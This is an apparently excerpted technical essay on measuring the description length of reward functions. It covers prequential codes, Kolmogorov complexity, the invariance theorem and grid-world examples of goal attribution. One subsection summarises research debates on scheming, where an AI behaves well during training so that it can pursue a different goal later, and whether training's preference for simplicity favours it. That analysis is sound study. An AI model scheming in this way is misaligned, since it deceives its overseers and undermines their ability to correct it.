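*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* gives the subtraction a firmer basis. The prequential code encodes only labels, so it is not obvious that the regret measures the length of the weights. The paper proves that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. This length assumes a code matched to the weights that training tends to produce. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret also had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

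The condition of a near-perfect fit matters for rewards. A takes 12.0 bits under Laplace's rule, and its 64 values would still take 7.8 bits given the final counts. The regret is the difference, only 4.2 bits, because the counts show that one cell in 64 has a reward but not which one. Using the regret as the length of A would therefore leave out the location of the goal. The total score needs the full prequential length unless the trained network reproduces every reward by itself.

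Practical shortcuts also add bits. Retraining a network after every example is slow, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* retrains only after each block of examples. If the learner that separates odd from even cells updates its counts only at the end of each row, B takes 14.2 bits instead of 10.1.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually build a reward model for a language model from a network already trained to predict text. They replace its last layer with a *reward head*, a set of weights that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a single number. If that representation has 4,096 components, the head has 4,097 parameters and takes 65,552 bits at 16 bits per parameter.

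Suppose the head was trained on 10,000 human judgements about which of two answers is better. Anyone who has the pretrained network, the training program, the random seed and the pairs of answers needs only the judgements to rebuild the head. Each judgement takes one bit, so describing the head takes at most 10,000 bits. The same limit holds for fine-tuning that changes every weight in the network, even if storing the changes would take billions of bits.

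A prequential code can lower the limit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) encodes each label using the current model's prediction, starting from the initial model, and updates the model after every label. If a pretrained model already predicts most of the judgements, the reward function takes few additional bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also uses the variational code for a small classifier on top of a network's representations, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the classifier's length.

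All these lengths leave out the pretrained network and the answers that people compared. In a smaller example, the learner that counts odd and even cells separately saves 56.6 bits on B because somebody built that distinction into it. Like the bits for a feature menu, the missing bits don't affect the order of goals described with the same network. But they differ between networks, so a reward that takes 500 bits given one network is not necessarily simpler than one that takes 2,000 bits given another.

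### Goals as pointers into a world model

If a trained network already contains a concept of honesty, describing the goal of promoting honesty may take only the few bits needed to point to that concept. Researchers disagree about whether a network's own goal has a length in this sense. The question matters to them because of *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. If training favours short goals, and schemers can have shorter goals than honest systems, training might favour schemers.

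In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes the argument with a toy model. He divides a system into a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective, and treats its total length as roughly the sum of their lengths. Any system that performs well in training needs to understand the world and to plan, so he assumes the first two parts are equally long across such systems and compares only the objectives.

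A system that directly values what its trainers want has to contain a full specification of it. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and can work out during operation what its trainers want to see, so its objective stays short however complicated the trainers' wishes are. Hubinger also considers a system whose objective points to a source of information about those wishes, and this objective falls between the other two in length. He acknowledges that real systems may not have this structure, and that the schemer has to do more computation, so a preference for fast algorithms would count against it.

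In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith doubts that the difference in length is large. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Leaving out one concept would then save at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would save even less, because it still needs the concept of honesty to understand its trainers and can leave out only the bits that point to it.

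To show how pointers could differ in length, Carlsmith imagines a numbered database of concepts in which "pleasure" is number 15 and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, is number 125,355. In a code that uses $2\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 1$ bits for the positive integer $k$, these pointers take 7 and 33 bits. He sees no strong reason why a network would work like this, or why a concept that is harder to represent should be harder to point to. Even with $2^{50}$ concepts, each can have its own 50-bit number. At one parameter per bit, he estimates that the shortest goal a schemer could have would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

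Whether a 50-bit difference in description length is small depends on how length affects which goal training selects. If training selected a goal of length $L$ bits with probability $2^{-L}$, a goal 50 bits shorter would be favored by about $10^{15}$ to 1. Carlsmith does not assume this. On the account he finds most convincing, simplicity helps because it frees parameters for other purposes, and freeing 50 parameters makes almost no difference. Evidence about how training selects between functions would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of their length.

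Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to this picture in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that a separate slot for the goal would be inefficient, because a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that its current goal does not require. Training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. In their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and a goal is an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there is no pointer to measure, although an observer could still score the behaviour with a reward function of their choice.

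Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many plans with a language model and selects the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the planner will find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. A reward function for "avoid lawsuits" would be short but would predict these actions poorly.

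Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simple". If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then calling schemers simple already assumes that they are likely. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction and calls this sense of simplicity trivial. Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that memorises its training data could give a constant answer everywhere else, which is simple, so by the same reasoning training should produce networks that memorise, but in practice networks usually generalise.

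A commenter on the essay replies that counting and simplicity are two views of the same prior. A short program fixes fewer bits of a random string, so more strings begin with it, as in the coin-tossing argument for Kraft's inequality. A program that leaves the goal unspecified could be shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. This answers the parody, because a simple rule that generalises also has more versions than a long list of memorised answers. The reply does not establish that training a neural network resembles drawing random programs, or that the network has a replaceable goal.

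If a network does have such a slot, its concepts form a feature menu learned in training rather than written by a researcher. Suppose a network that plans on the grid has 82 concepts, one for each of the 64 cells, the 16 rows and columns, and the two checkerboard colours. If all pointers are equally long, A, B and D take 6.4 bits each, and C has no pointer. An observer could test for the slot by changing the pointer inside the network and checking whether the agent competently pursues the new goal. If the network has no replaceable pointer, the 6.4 bits would be a description length only in the observer's menu.

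### Learned rewards that are simple in the wrong way

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) suggest that objectives may be simpler than the policies that achieve them. In an example they borrow, a friend drives you to the airport in a strange city, and you can predict where you will arrive without being able to predict the turns. They expect policies to become more complicated as agents become more capable, while the complexity of human objectives grows slowly or not at all.

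They did not measure either length. The comparison also depends on the representation language. On a 16 by 16 grid, the pruned network for D still takes 36.5 bits, with −14 in place of −6, while the table for D and a list of the actions in an arbitrary policy both become four times as long.

Their experiments concern a different problem, that a learned reward network may not compute the intended objective. They trained a network to reproduce the reward in a small grid world, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block in one of two corners. The training data came from an expert agent and contained the true rewards, so the rewards were free of human error. The correct rule compares the goal's position before a move with the agent's position after it.

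The network seemed to ignore the image from before the move. Michaud and colleagues suspected that it had learned to output 0 whenever a goal block was visible after the move and 1 otherwise, which works because an agent that reaches the block hides it. They tested this with handmade images. When they removed the block, the network output nearly 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. With a block in each corner, it output about 0 even when the agent reached one of them.

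The learned rule needs only one image and does not compare positions, so it would be shorter than the true rule in many languages. Because both rules fit the expert's data, a length penalty in those languages would select the wrong one. An agent trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, including in a version of the world with two blocks. Michaud and colleagues point out that this agent would fail if the world contained an object that removes the goal blocks, because the learned reward would lead it to that object.

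In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network responded most to the score on the screen, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the displayed score lags one step behind, the network responded to the ball instead. Removing the score from the screen made the Seaquest network's predictions much noisier but hardly changed the Breakout network's predictions.

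## The constant-overhead guarantee and why small languages lack it

The checkerboard B takes 12 bits in the eight-symbol grammar, 66.7 as a list of cells and 318.4 as a pruned network. A standard result in algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of program lengths, is that an object's description lengths in any two sufficiently powerful languages differ by at most a constant. But most languages for rewards are too weak for this result to apply, and for short goals the constant can be larger than the lengths themselves.

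### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Think of a programming language as a machine $U$ that takes a string of bits, the program, and either outputs another string or runs forever. A program describes a reward on the grid if it outputs the reward's table, the 64 values in a fixed order. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

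$$C_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

Theorists write $K$ for the slightly larger version in which the programs form a prefix code. Both versions have a conditional form. For example, $C(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ given $y$ as an extra input. For rewards, $y$ could be the size of the grid, which the observer already knows.

A machine $U$ is universal if, for every other machine $V$, there is a fixed string $v$ such that $U(vp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. The string $v$ is an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$'s language.

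The invariance theorem follows in a few lines. Let $p$ be the shortest program that makes $V$ output $x$. Put the interpreter in front of it. The program $vp$ makes $U$ output $x$, and its length is $|v| + |p|$, so

$$C_U(x) \le C_V(x) + |v|.$$

The same interpreter works for every $x$, so $|v|$ does not depend on $x$. If $V$ is also universal, it has an interpreter $w$ for $U$, and the same argument gives $C_V(x) \le C_U(x) + |w|$. The two description lengths therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

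The first inequality requires only that $U$ be universal, and $V$ can be arbitrarily weak. A universal language therefore describes every reward in at most a constant number of bits more than the eight-symbol grammar does, but the grammar has no such bound relative to a universal language.

The theorem depends on this strict definition of "universal". *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that runs a program only if it is written out twice. This machine can compute everything that $U$ can, but every description is twice as long, so the overhead grows with the object's complexity.

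When $U$ is universal, no algorithm can compute $C_U(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a short program could use it to find and output the first string whose complexity is at least a million, but by definition no short program outputs that string. In general, we can only run more programs for longer, which gives upper bounds that eventually reach the true value, but we can't tell when they have reached it. The grammar avoids this problem because evaluating an expression always terminates.

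### How large the constant is

The theorem puts no limit on the length of the interpreters. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several estimates. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits", which would make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Leonid Levin wanted a constant of a few tens of bits, because complexity often appears in an exponent, as in the prior $2^{-L}$. John Tromp compressed a universal program in combinatory logic, a minimal programming language, to 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits for more ordinary languages.

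The longest possible table on the 8 by 8 grid has 64 bits. Even Tromp's 425 bits could change prior odds by a factor of $2^{425}$.

For comparing two goals, the relevant quantity is the sum of the interpreters. Combining the two inequalities, once for a goal $x$ and once for a goal $y$, gives

$$C_U(x) - C_U(y) \le C_V(x) - C_V(y) + |v| + |w|.$$

So if $x$ is shorter than $y$ in $V$'s language, it is certain to be shorter in $U$'s only when the gap exceeds $|v| + |w|$. If each interpreter is 300 bits long, the gap must exceed 600 bits, but even a 24 by 24 grid has only 576 cells.

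A suitable choice of language can always reverse a smaller gap. Take any universal machine $U$ and build a machine $U'$ on which the program 0 outputs the table for C, and any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its bits on $U$. C now takes one bit, and every other reward takes one bit more than on $U$. $U'$ is universal because the single bit 1 is an interpreter for $U$. The same construction works for any finite object, so given any two, either one has the shorter description in some universal language.

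In *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, Müller applies this construction to a string of a million random bits, shortening its description from about a million bits to one bit.

Converting programs for $U'$ into programs for $U$ requires an interpreter that contains C's table, so the interpreter's length is roughly the complexity of C plus a little overhead. A constant as large as a goal's own length is therefore enough to make that goal the simplest. Ignoring constants of that size means ignoring the differences that the length penalty is meant to measure.

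### Small languages on a growing grid

For tables, lists and small grammars, there isn't even a constant. The clearest evidence is the checkerboard on an $n$ by $n$ grid. In the grammar, "mod2(row + col)" contains no numbers, so it takes 12 bits on a grid of any size. In the sparse code, half the cells pay, and for even $n$ the length is

$$\log_2(n^2+1) + \log_2\binom{n^2}{n^2/2} \approx n^2 + \log_2 n - 0.3.$$

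| Grid | Grammar | Sparse list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 12 | 66.7 | 54.7 |
| 16 by 16 | 12 | 259.7 | 247.7 |
| 32 by 32 | 12 | 1,028.7 | 1,016.7 |

The overhead exceeds any proposed constant once the grid is large enough. The proof of the invariance theorem fails at its first step because a list of cells cannot contain an interpreter for the grammar. For example, writing "mod2" at the front of the list does not make the decoder calculate remainders.

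More expressive languages have the same problem if all their programs halt. Müller notes that the class of machines that halt on every input has no universal member, and a standard diagonal argument shows why. Suppose an always-halting machine $U$ had an interpreter for every always-halting machine. Let $V$ be the machine that takes a string $p$, runs $U$ on $p$ written twice, and adds a 1 to the end of the output. $V$ always halts, so $U$ has an interpreter $v$ for it. Then $V(v)$ equals $U(vv)$ by the definition of an interpreter, but it also equals $U(vv)$ with an extra 1 by the construction of $V$, so no such $U$ can exist.

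Finite automata are weaker still. *Some Considerations on Universality* (2009) reports that no finite automaton can simulate all the others, provided that a finite-state device can compute the encoding of the simulated automaton. An automaton can simulate every automaton with up to $k$ states, but it needs more than $k$ states itself.

*Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers* (Calude, Salomaa and Roblot, 2010) partly restores the guarantee for transducers, which are finite automata that write output as they read. No transducer can interpret all the others, so the paper includes the transducer in the description. A string's finite-state complexity is the smallest combined length, in bits, of an encoded transducer and an input that makes it output the string. For any transducer that can output the string, the complexity is therefore at most the length of the input it needs plus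 the size of its encoding. A transducer that copies its input takes 8 bits to encode, so no string of length $N$ has a complexity above $N + 8$.

This guarantee covers other transducers but not grammars or programs. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) describes an encoding in which each bit in a transition's output adds two bits to the transducer. If the longest output is $m$ bits, the transducer needs at least $n^2/m$ bits of input to write a table of $n^2$ bits. The total is at least $2m + n^2/m$, which is never less than $2.83n$. Every reward's description therefore gets longer as the grid grows, even that of the reward that is 0 everywhere. A transducer that writes two rows of the checkerboard for each input bit takes about $4.5n$ bits, or 36 on the 8 by 8 grid and 72 on the 16 by 16. This is far shorter than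 the list, but the gap between it and the grammar's 12 bits still grows without limit.

*Automatic Kolmogorov complexity, normality and finite state dimension revisited* (2017) points out that finite-state complexity also depends on how one encodes the transducers. Zenil and colleagues call it invariant, but they say only that a computable function converts the complexity under one encoding into the complexity under another, which is weaker than bounding their difference by a constant.

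Other languages lack the guarantee simply because they cannot express some rewards. A list expresses C in 25.3 bits, but no finite number of extra bits would be enough to express it with the menu of eight features.

On a fixed grid of 64 cells, any two languages that can express every 0/1 reward have a largest difference in description length, because there are only $2^{64}$ such rewards. Between the table and the sparse list, the largest difference is 58.0 bits, for the reward that is 0 everywhere. But A, C and D take 12.0, 25.3 and 38.1 bits as lists, so a bound of 58 bits permits almost any ranking of the three. On the 16 by 16 grid, the largest difference between the table and the list grows to 248.0 bits.

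### Looking for a natural language

One could try to avoid all this by agreeing on a reference machine, and Müller explored an attractive way to choose one. $U'$ needs only one bit to emulate $U$, while $U$ needs a whole description of C to emulate $U'$. Contrived machines may be harder to emulate in general. If so, a machine's naturalness could be measured by how often other machines emulate it when given random input.

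Müller considers a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and then behaves like some machine, possibly a different one, on the rest of the input. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine. A string's complexity could then be defined from its weighted average probability over all the machines.

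The walk does not settle. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, hands over to an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0, and otherwise becomes $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving the series at step $i$ is $2^{-i}$, so a walk that starts at $M_1$ stays in it forever with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29.$$

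A walk that can drift away like this has no stable long-run distribution. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can give it a stable distribution, but someone has to choose the set. Müller argues more generally that if a set of machines works, applying the same computable, reversible relabelling to all their outputs produces another set that works equally well but assigns its probabilities to different strings.

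On the grid, such a relabelling could be a different order for the table's cells. If the four cells of C come first, its table is four 1s followed by sixty 0s, and a universal machine might well describe it more briefly than D. The usual row-by-row order is more familiar to us, but familiarity isn't a mathematical property of the machine. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant will run into this ambiguity. The theorem rules out his own construction and close relatives of it, and for all other attempts he argues from the renaming problem.

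A stricter definition of a good machine does not narrow the choice either. Kolmogorov required a machine to be *optimal*, meaning that its descriptions are at most a constant longer than those of any other machine. Ray Solomonoff had already proposed the stronger requirement that it be universal, meaning that it can run any other machine's programs when a fixed interpreter for that machine is placed in front of them. Every universal machine is optimal, but an optimal machine that accepts only programs of even length is not universal.

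Bauwens and colleagues show that the distinction between optimal and universal machines makes no difference to description lengths. For every optimal machine, there is a universal one with exactly the same complexity function. A program that begins with a long run of zeros can itself be compressed, so it is never the shortest description of anything. Their proof redefines these programs to run a universal machine, which leaves all the shortest lengths unchanged. Universal machines can therefore have unusual complexity functions, including some whose values are all even and others whose values are all odd.

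Bauwens and colleagues also mention large language models as a possible source of prior probabilities, but people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

### Estimates from small Turing machines

Another approach is to look at what very small machines actually produce. Its theoretical basis is Levin's coding theorem. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a universal prefix machine outputs $x$ when its program consists of random bits. Then

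$$K(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{m(x)} + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a term that stays below some constant. A string that random programs produce often has a short program.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) replaced random programs with all 26.6 trillion Turing machines that have 5 states and 2 symbols. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Symmetries let the researchers skip running about two thirds of the machines, and they stopped each run after 500 steps. The calculation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. The longest had 49 bits, so this method cannot yet score the 64-bit tables of our grid.

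A 3 by 3 grid is small enough for the machines to have produced its checkerboard, which is 010101010 when read row by row. They produced this string more often than at least one shorter string, and the same is true of 000010000, which gives reward only in the centre. On a grid of even width, the checkerboard doesn't alternate when read row by row, because each row starts with the value that ended the previous row. The string depends on the order in which the cells are read, so that order is again part of the language.

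To test whether the results were stable, Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared them with an earlier run of all the 4-state machines. The probabilities from the 4-state machines explained 99.23% of the variation in those from the 5-state machines. The rank correlation across all 1,832 strings the 4-state machines produced was 0.9305, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that adding a state changes little, but weaker evidence about changing languages, because both sets follow the same rules and every 4-state machine has a 5-state equivalent that never uses its last state. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues also found that the estimates agree with the number of instructions the machines used to produce each string.

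Zenil and colleagues compared complexity estimates from transducers, 40,000 context-free grammars (which build strings by repeatedly replacing symbols) and Turing machines with limited running time against estimates from unrestricted Turing machines. They report that all the estimates are correlated in rank, and that even the weakest model reproduces up to 60% of the bias towards simple strings. They take this to suggest that arbitrary choices of machine matter less than one might fear.

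Some of the agreement comes from the design. The time-limited machines were the same 4-state Turing machines stopped early. Every machine that ever halts does so within 107 steps, the highest limit, so at that limit the two sets are identical and correlate perfectly. The transducers are a better test, and their rank correlation with the Turing machines levelled off below 0.9 on Kendall's measure, which is stricter. The weaker models also failed to produce the most random strings. Of the 8,190 strings of up to 12 bits, the 5-state Turing machines produced all but 2, while the two transducer methods produced 294 and 1,038.

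The total score depends on the lengths themselves, so two languages could rank strings in the same order and still require different amounts of evidence to overrule the prior. Among the twenty strings that the context-free grammars generated most often, the most common was only about twice as common as the least common, a difference of 1.0 bits. For the 5-state Turing machines, repeating the string 1011 once makes it about 7,000 times rarer, a difference of 12.8 bits.

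Zenil and colleagues also average each string's frequency with the frequencies of its reverse and its complement (the string with 0s and 1s swapped). For a reward table, this gives a goal the same description length as that goal on a board rotated 180 degrees. The corners (0,0) and (7,7) therefore have the same length, although the grammar has a short expression for (0,0) that does not work for (7,7).

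Vitányi objects to interpreting these estimates as Kolmogorov complexities. The proof of the coding theorem uses a special machine to decode a complicated code, and the theorem's constant includes the description of that machine. He puts the constant at far more than 100 bits, while the complexities being estimated are probably below 20 bits. He calls the method "only suggestive". He also points out that one published formula gives machine number $i$ a weight of $1/i$, and these weights add up to infinity, so they cannot be probabilities.

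Its supporters concede part of this. Soler-Toscano and colleagues and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) both say that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and greatly affects short strings. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) notes that different machines can even order short strings differently, and presents the method as a kind of average over random machines.

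Vitányi's objection is less damaging for an observer who wants a prior on rewards. The output frequencies of the 5-state machines add up to 1, so they define a valid code whatever the constant in the coding theorem is. Like the other representation languages, this code gives a definite length to each of the 512 possible 0/1 rewards on a 3 by 3 grid. It isn't neutral, because it depends on the choice of machine type, number of states and order of the cells.

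### A definition that tolerates the constant

Another option is to draw conclusions only from gaps much larger than the constant. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, does this in a definition of goal-directed intelligence. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $u$ and a set of beliefs $\zeta$ about the environment such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by that standard satisfies

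$$K(\pi') \ge K(u) + D(\zeta) + g.$$

Here $D(\zeta)$ is the number of bits assigned to the beliefs, which grows as they depart from Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours environments with short programs. Intelligence in this sense is the length in bits of the shortest policy that is good enough, minus the total bits for the goal and the beliefs.

The reward that copies a policy scores about 0, because it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy. Switching to another universal machine changes each complexity by at most a constant, so it also changes $g$ by at most a constant. In this respect, $g$ improves on the older Legg–Hutter measure, which scores an agent by its average performance across all computable environments. Under that measure, a badly chosen machine can make the ideal agent repeat a single action forever, because any other action might lead to an inescapable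 "hell".

An unknown constant in $g$ makes small values meaningless, and on the grid all values are small. A program can contain reward A, the rules of the grid and a general planning algorithm, and use them to work out the best action in every cell. The shortest optimal policy is therefore at most as long as the goal, the environment and the planner combined. However well the agent walks to (5,2), its $g$ cannot exceed roughly the length of the planner, which is the same kind of overhead that the definition leaves undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about copying rewards similarly applies only to languages in which the necessary operations are short.

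The definition separates agents more sharply when no computable planner can do as well as the policy. This can happen when beliefs are based on Solomonoff's prior, because that prior is uncomputable. Some policies then have infinite $g$, and they are the same policies for every machine, but no computer can run them.

Kosoy's other version, for agents that a computer can run, counts computation as well as description length. It includes the logarithm of the running time, the memory used, and the resources for any preparatory calculation, and uses a weight to convert each to bits. An agent can then score highly by doing something easy to specify but hard to calculate, such as playing Go well. The score also depends on the choice of weights.

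### A guarantee built by hand

An observer can do without a universal language by extending the one-bit choice between list and grammar to any number of small languages. Start each description with a selector that names one of $m$ languages, then write the reward in that language. If the selector gives each language an equal share of the probability, it takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and the length of a reward $R$ is

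$$L_{\text{sel}}(R) = \log_2 m + \min_i L_i(R).$$

The combined code is a prefix code if each of the $m$ languages is one, because the selector identifies the decoder for the rest of the description. Each language contributes at most $1/m$ to the sum in Kraft's inequality, so the sum is at most 1. Each reward's description is at most $\log_2 m$ bits longer than its shortest description across the $m$ languages.

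For the table, the sparse list and the grammar, the selector takes $\log_2 3 = 1.6$ bits.

| Reward | Table | Sparse list | Grammar | With selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 12.0 | 27 | 13.6 |
| B | 64 | 66.7 | 12 | 13.6 |
| C | 64 | 25.3 | 96 | 26.9 |
| D | 64 | 38.1 | 12 | 13.6 |

A is much shorter than B as a list and much longer in the grammar, but when the languages are pooled, each takes 13.6 bits. The guarantee also holds on larger grids, where B still takes 13.6 bits. This is in effect the invariance theorem with the interpreters built into the decoder in advance, so the overhead is 1.6 bits instead of hundreds or thousands, and the guarantee covers only the three languages in the pool.

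The observer still has to choose the pool, and the selector cannot use a regularity that none of the pool's languages can express. If the grammar lacks "mod2", B's shortest description is the table, and its length rises to 65.6 bits, while the other three lengths don't change.

Adding languages can be just as arbitrary. Suppose a fourth language has a single expression, which stands for C. The 2-bit selector that names this language is then enough to specify C, while the other rewards take 14.0 bits each. C, the only goal without an evident pattern, becomes the simplest by 12 bits. The same trick gave C a one-bit program on $U'$.

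The observer can prevent this by giving a smaller share of the probability to languages that take longer to define. Naming a language $i$ with share $w_i$ takes $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits, so a language made for C would take more bits to name because its definition has to include C's cells. But measuring the length of a definition requires yet another language, and if that one is universal, the unknown constant returns.

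Including every possible language in the pool does not help. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, proves that if the vocabulary includes every possible set of states, a single term can express any behaviour, so all behaviours have equally simple statements. The equivalent on the grid is a pool of $2^{64}$ languages, each made for one reward. The selector then takes 64 bits and the rest of the description takes none, so every reward has the same description length as in the plain table.

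## How far the choice of language changes the attributed goal

Of the four rewards on the grid, A, B and D each have the shortest description in at least one language. The table gives the length in bits of the shortest expression found for each reward in each language. A dash means the language cannot express that reward.

| Language | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit table | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
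| Sparse list | 12.0 | 66.7 | 25.3 | 38.1 |
| Eight-feature menu | 6.2 | 6.2 | – | 6.2 |
| Row and column menu | – | – | – | 8.1 |
| Regression tree | 16 | 170 | 58 | 9 |
| Eight-symbol grammar | 27 | 12 | 96 | 12 |
| Grammar without "mod2" | 27 | 117 | 96 | 12 |
| Grammar with "cell" | 9.2 | 12.7 | 46.2 | 12.5 |
| Typed grammar | 20 | 8 | 79 | 9 |
| Prequential code, odd and even cells apart | 15.1 | 10.1 | 28.0 | 40.4 |
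| Pruned network | 107.9 | 318.4 | 265.2 | 36.5 |

A is 54.7 bits shorter than B as a sparse list and 15 bits longer in the eight-symbol grammar. These differences correspond to prior odds of about $3 \times 10^{16}$ to 1 for A with the sparse list and 32,768 to 1 for B with the grammar. The order depends on the language in five of the six pairs formed by the four rewards. The exception is A and C, because C is never shorter than A in this table and would be shorter only in a language built for it.

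### The same steps, seen by four observers

A prior is only one of the two terms in the total score, so these reversals matter only if they persist after some evidence is added. Suppose an experimenter puts the agent in a cell next to (5,2), and the agent steps onto (5,2) and then stays there for one step. The experimenter repeats this $m$ times, moving the starting cell clockwise around the four neighbours of (5,2).

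Under A, each action is the only optimal one when it is taken, so encoding both takes 0 bits. Under B, the starting cell has reward 0 and the four cells around it have reward 1, so four moves are equally good and encoding the first action takes 2 bits. Staying is then the only optimal action, so it takes 0 bits. An agent pursuing C or D would not stay at (5,2), so an observer who assumes perfect rationality can rule out both.

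In the grammar, A therefore totals 27 bits and B totals $12 + 2m$. After seven restarts B has the lower total, 26 bits against 27, but after eight A does, 27 bits against 28. With the sparse list, A has the lower total from the start, and the gap only grows.

The observer can also list the actions without attributing a goal, which takes $2\log_2 5 = 4.64$ bits per restart. The next table shows which of A to D, if any, gives a lower total than that list and all the other rewards.

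| Restarts | Eight-feature menu | Sparse list | Grammar | One-bit table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no goal | no goal | no goal | no goal |
| 2 | A | no goal | no goal | no goal |
| 3–4 | A | A | no goal | no goal |
| 5–7 | A | A | B | no goal |
| 8–13 | A | A | A | no goal |
| 14 or more | A | A | A | A |

After six restarts, observers who have seen the same twelve actions disagree about whether the agent wants one particular cell, any odd cell, or nothing.

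The grammar column changes again if its observer may use any expression instead of just these four rewards. The expression "mod2 row" gives a reward of 1 on every odd row and takes 6 bits. It predicts the actions less well than B, needing 2.58 bits for a start above or below (5,2) and 3.17 for a start to the left or right. After four restarts, its total is still lower than the plain list's, at 17.5 bits against 18.6, and it stays below B's until the seventh. By then, the expression "row = 1 + col + col" has a lower total than both "mod2 row" and B. It takes 24 bits and gives a reward at (1,0), (3,1), (5,2) and (7,3), but the cells other than (5,2) are too far away to affect the agent's actions. It predicts every action, as A does, and is three bits shorter.

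So an observer who searches the grammar well enough to find these two expressions never attributes A or B, however many restarts there are. The attribution of B up to seven restarts and A from the eighth depended on the short list of candidates as much as on the language. The attributed goal is more stable with the sparse list, because no other reward of 12.0 bits or fewer predicts these actions as well as A does, so widening the search leaves A in first place.

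An observer with the sparse list does worse when the agent really pursues B. From the same starting cells, that agent steps at random onto one of nine cells: (5,2) and the eight cells two steps away from it. Listing those nine cells takes 40.7 bits, compared with 66.7 for B, and predicts the actions equally well, so the observer will never attribute B on this evidence. The two rewards would predict different behavior if the agent started at (0,0), where B predicts a single step and the nine-cell reward predicts a walk of five.

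### When evidence outweighs the language

Write $L(R)$ for the length of a reward and $E(R)$ for the bits needed to encode the observed actions given that reward. An observer prefers $R_1$ to $R_2$ when

$$E(R_2) - E(R_1) > L(R_1) - L(R_2).$$

The evidence for $R_1$, on the left side, is the same in every language, but the length gap on the right side depends on the language. Two observers with different languages therefore rank $R_1$ and $R_2$ differently exactly when the evidence lies between their length gaps. For A against B, the evidence is $2m$ bits. The gap is 15 bits in the eight-symbol grammar, 12 in the typed grammar, 5.0 in the prequential code, and zero or negative in the table, the sparse list, the eight-feature menu and the network. Eight restarts are enough to put A ahead of B in every language in the first table that can express both.

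By the same reasoning, the constant-overhead guarantee limits how long users of two universal languages can disagree about A and B. If each language has a 300-bit interpreter for the other, then at 2 bits per restart the users could disagree over a stretch of up to 300 restarts.

Each observed action can also provide only a limited amount of evidence for a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better the hypothesis "this system pursues this utility function, with some degree of competence" predicts a system's actions than uniformly random choice does. They prove that this advantage can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions, summed over the decisions. With five actions on the grid, the limit is 2.32 bits per action. A reward of $L$ bits therefore needs at least $L/2.32$ observed actions before it can describe them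 in fewer bits than a plain list of the actions. That minimum is 6 actions for A as a sparse list and 28 for A in the table.

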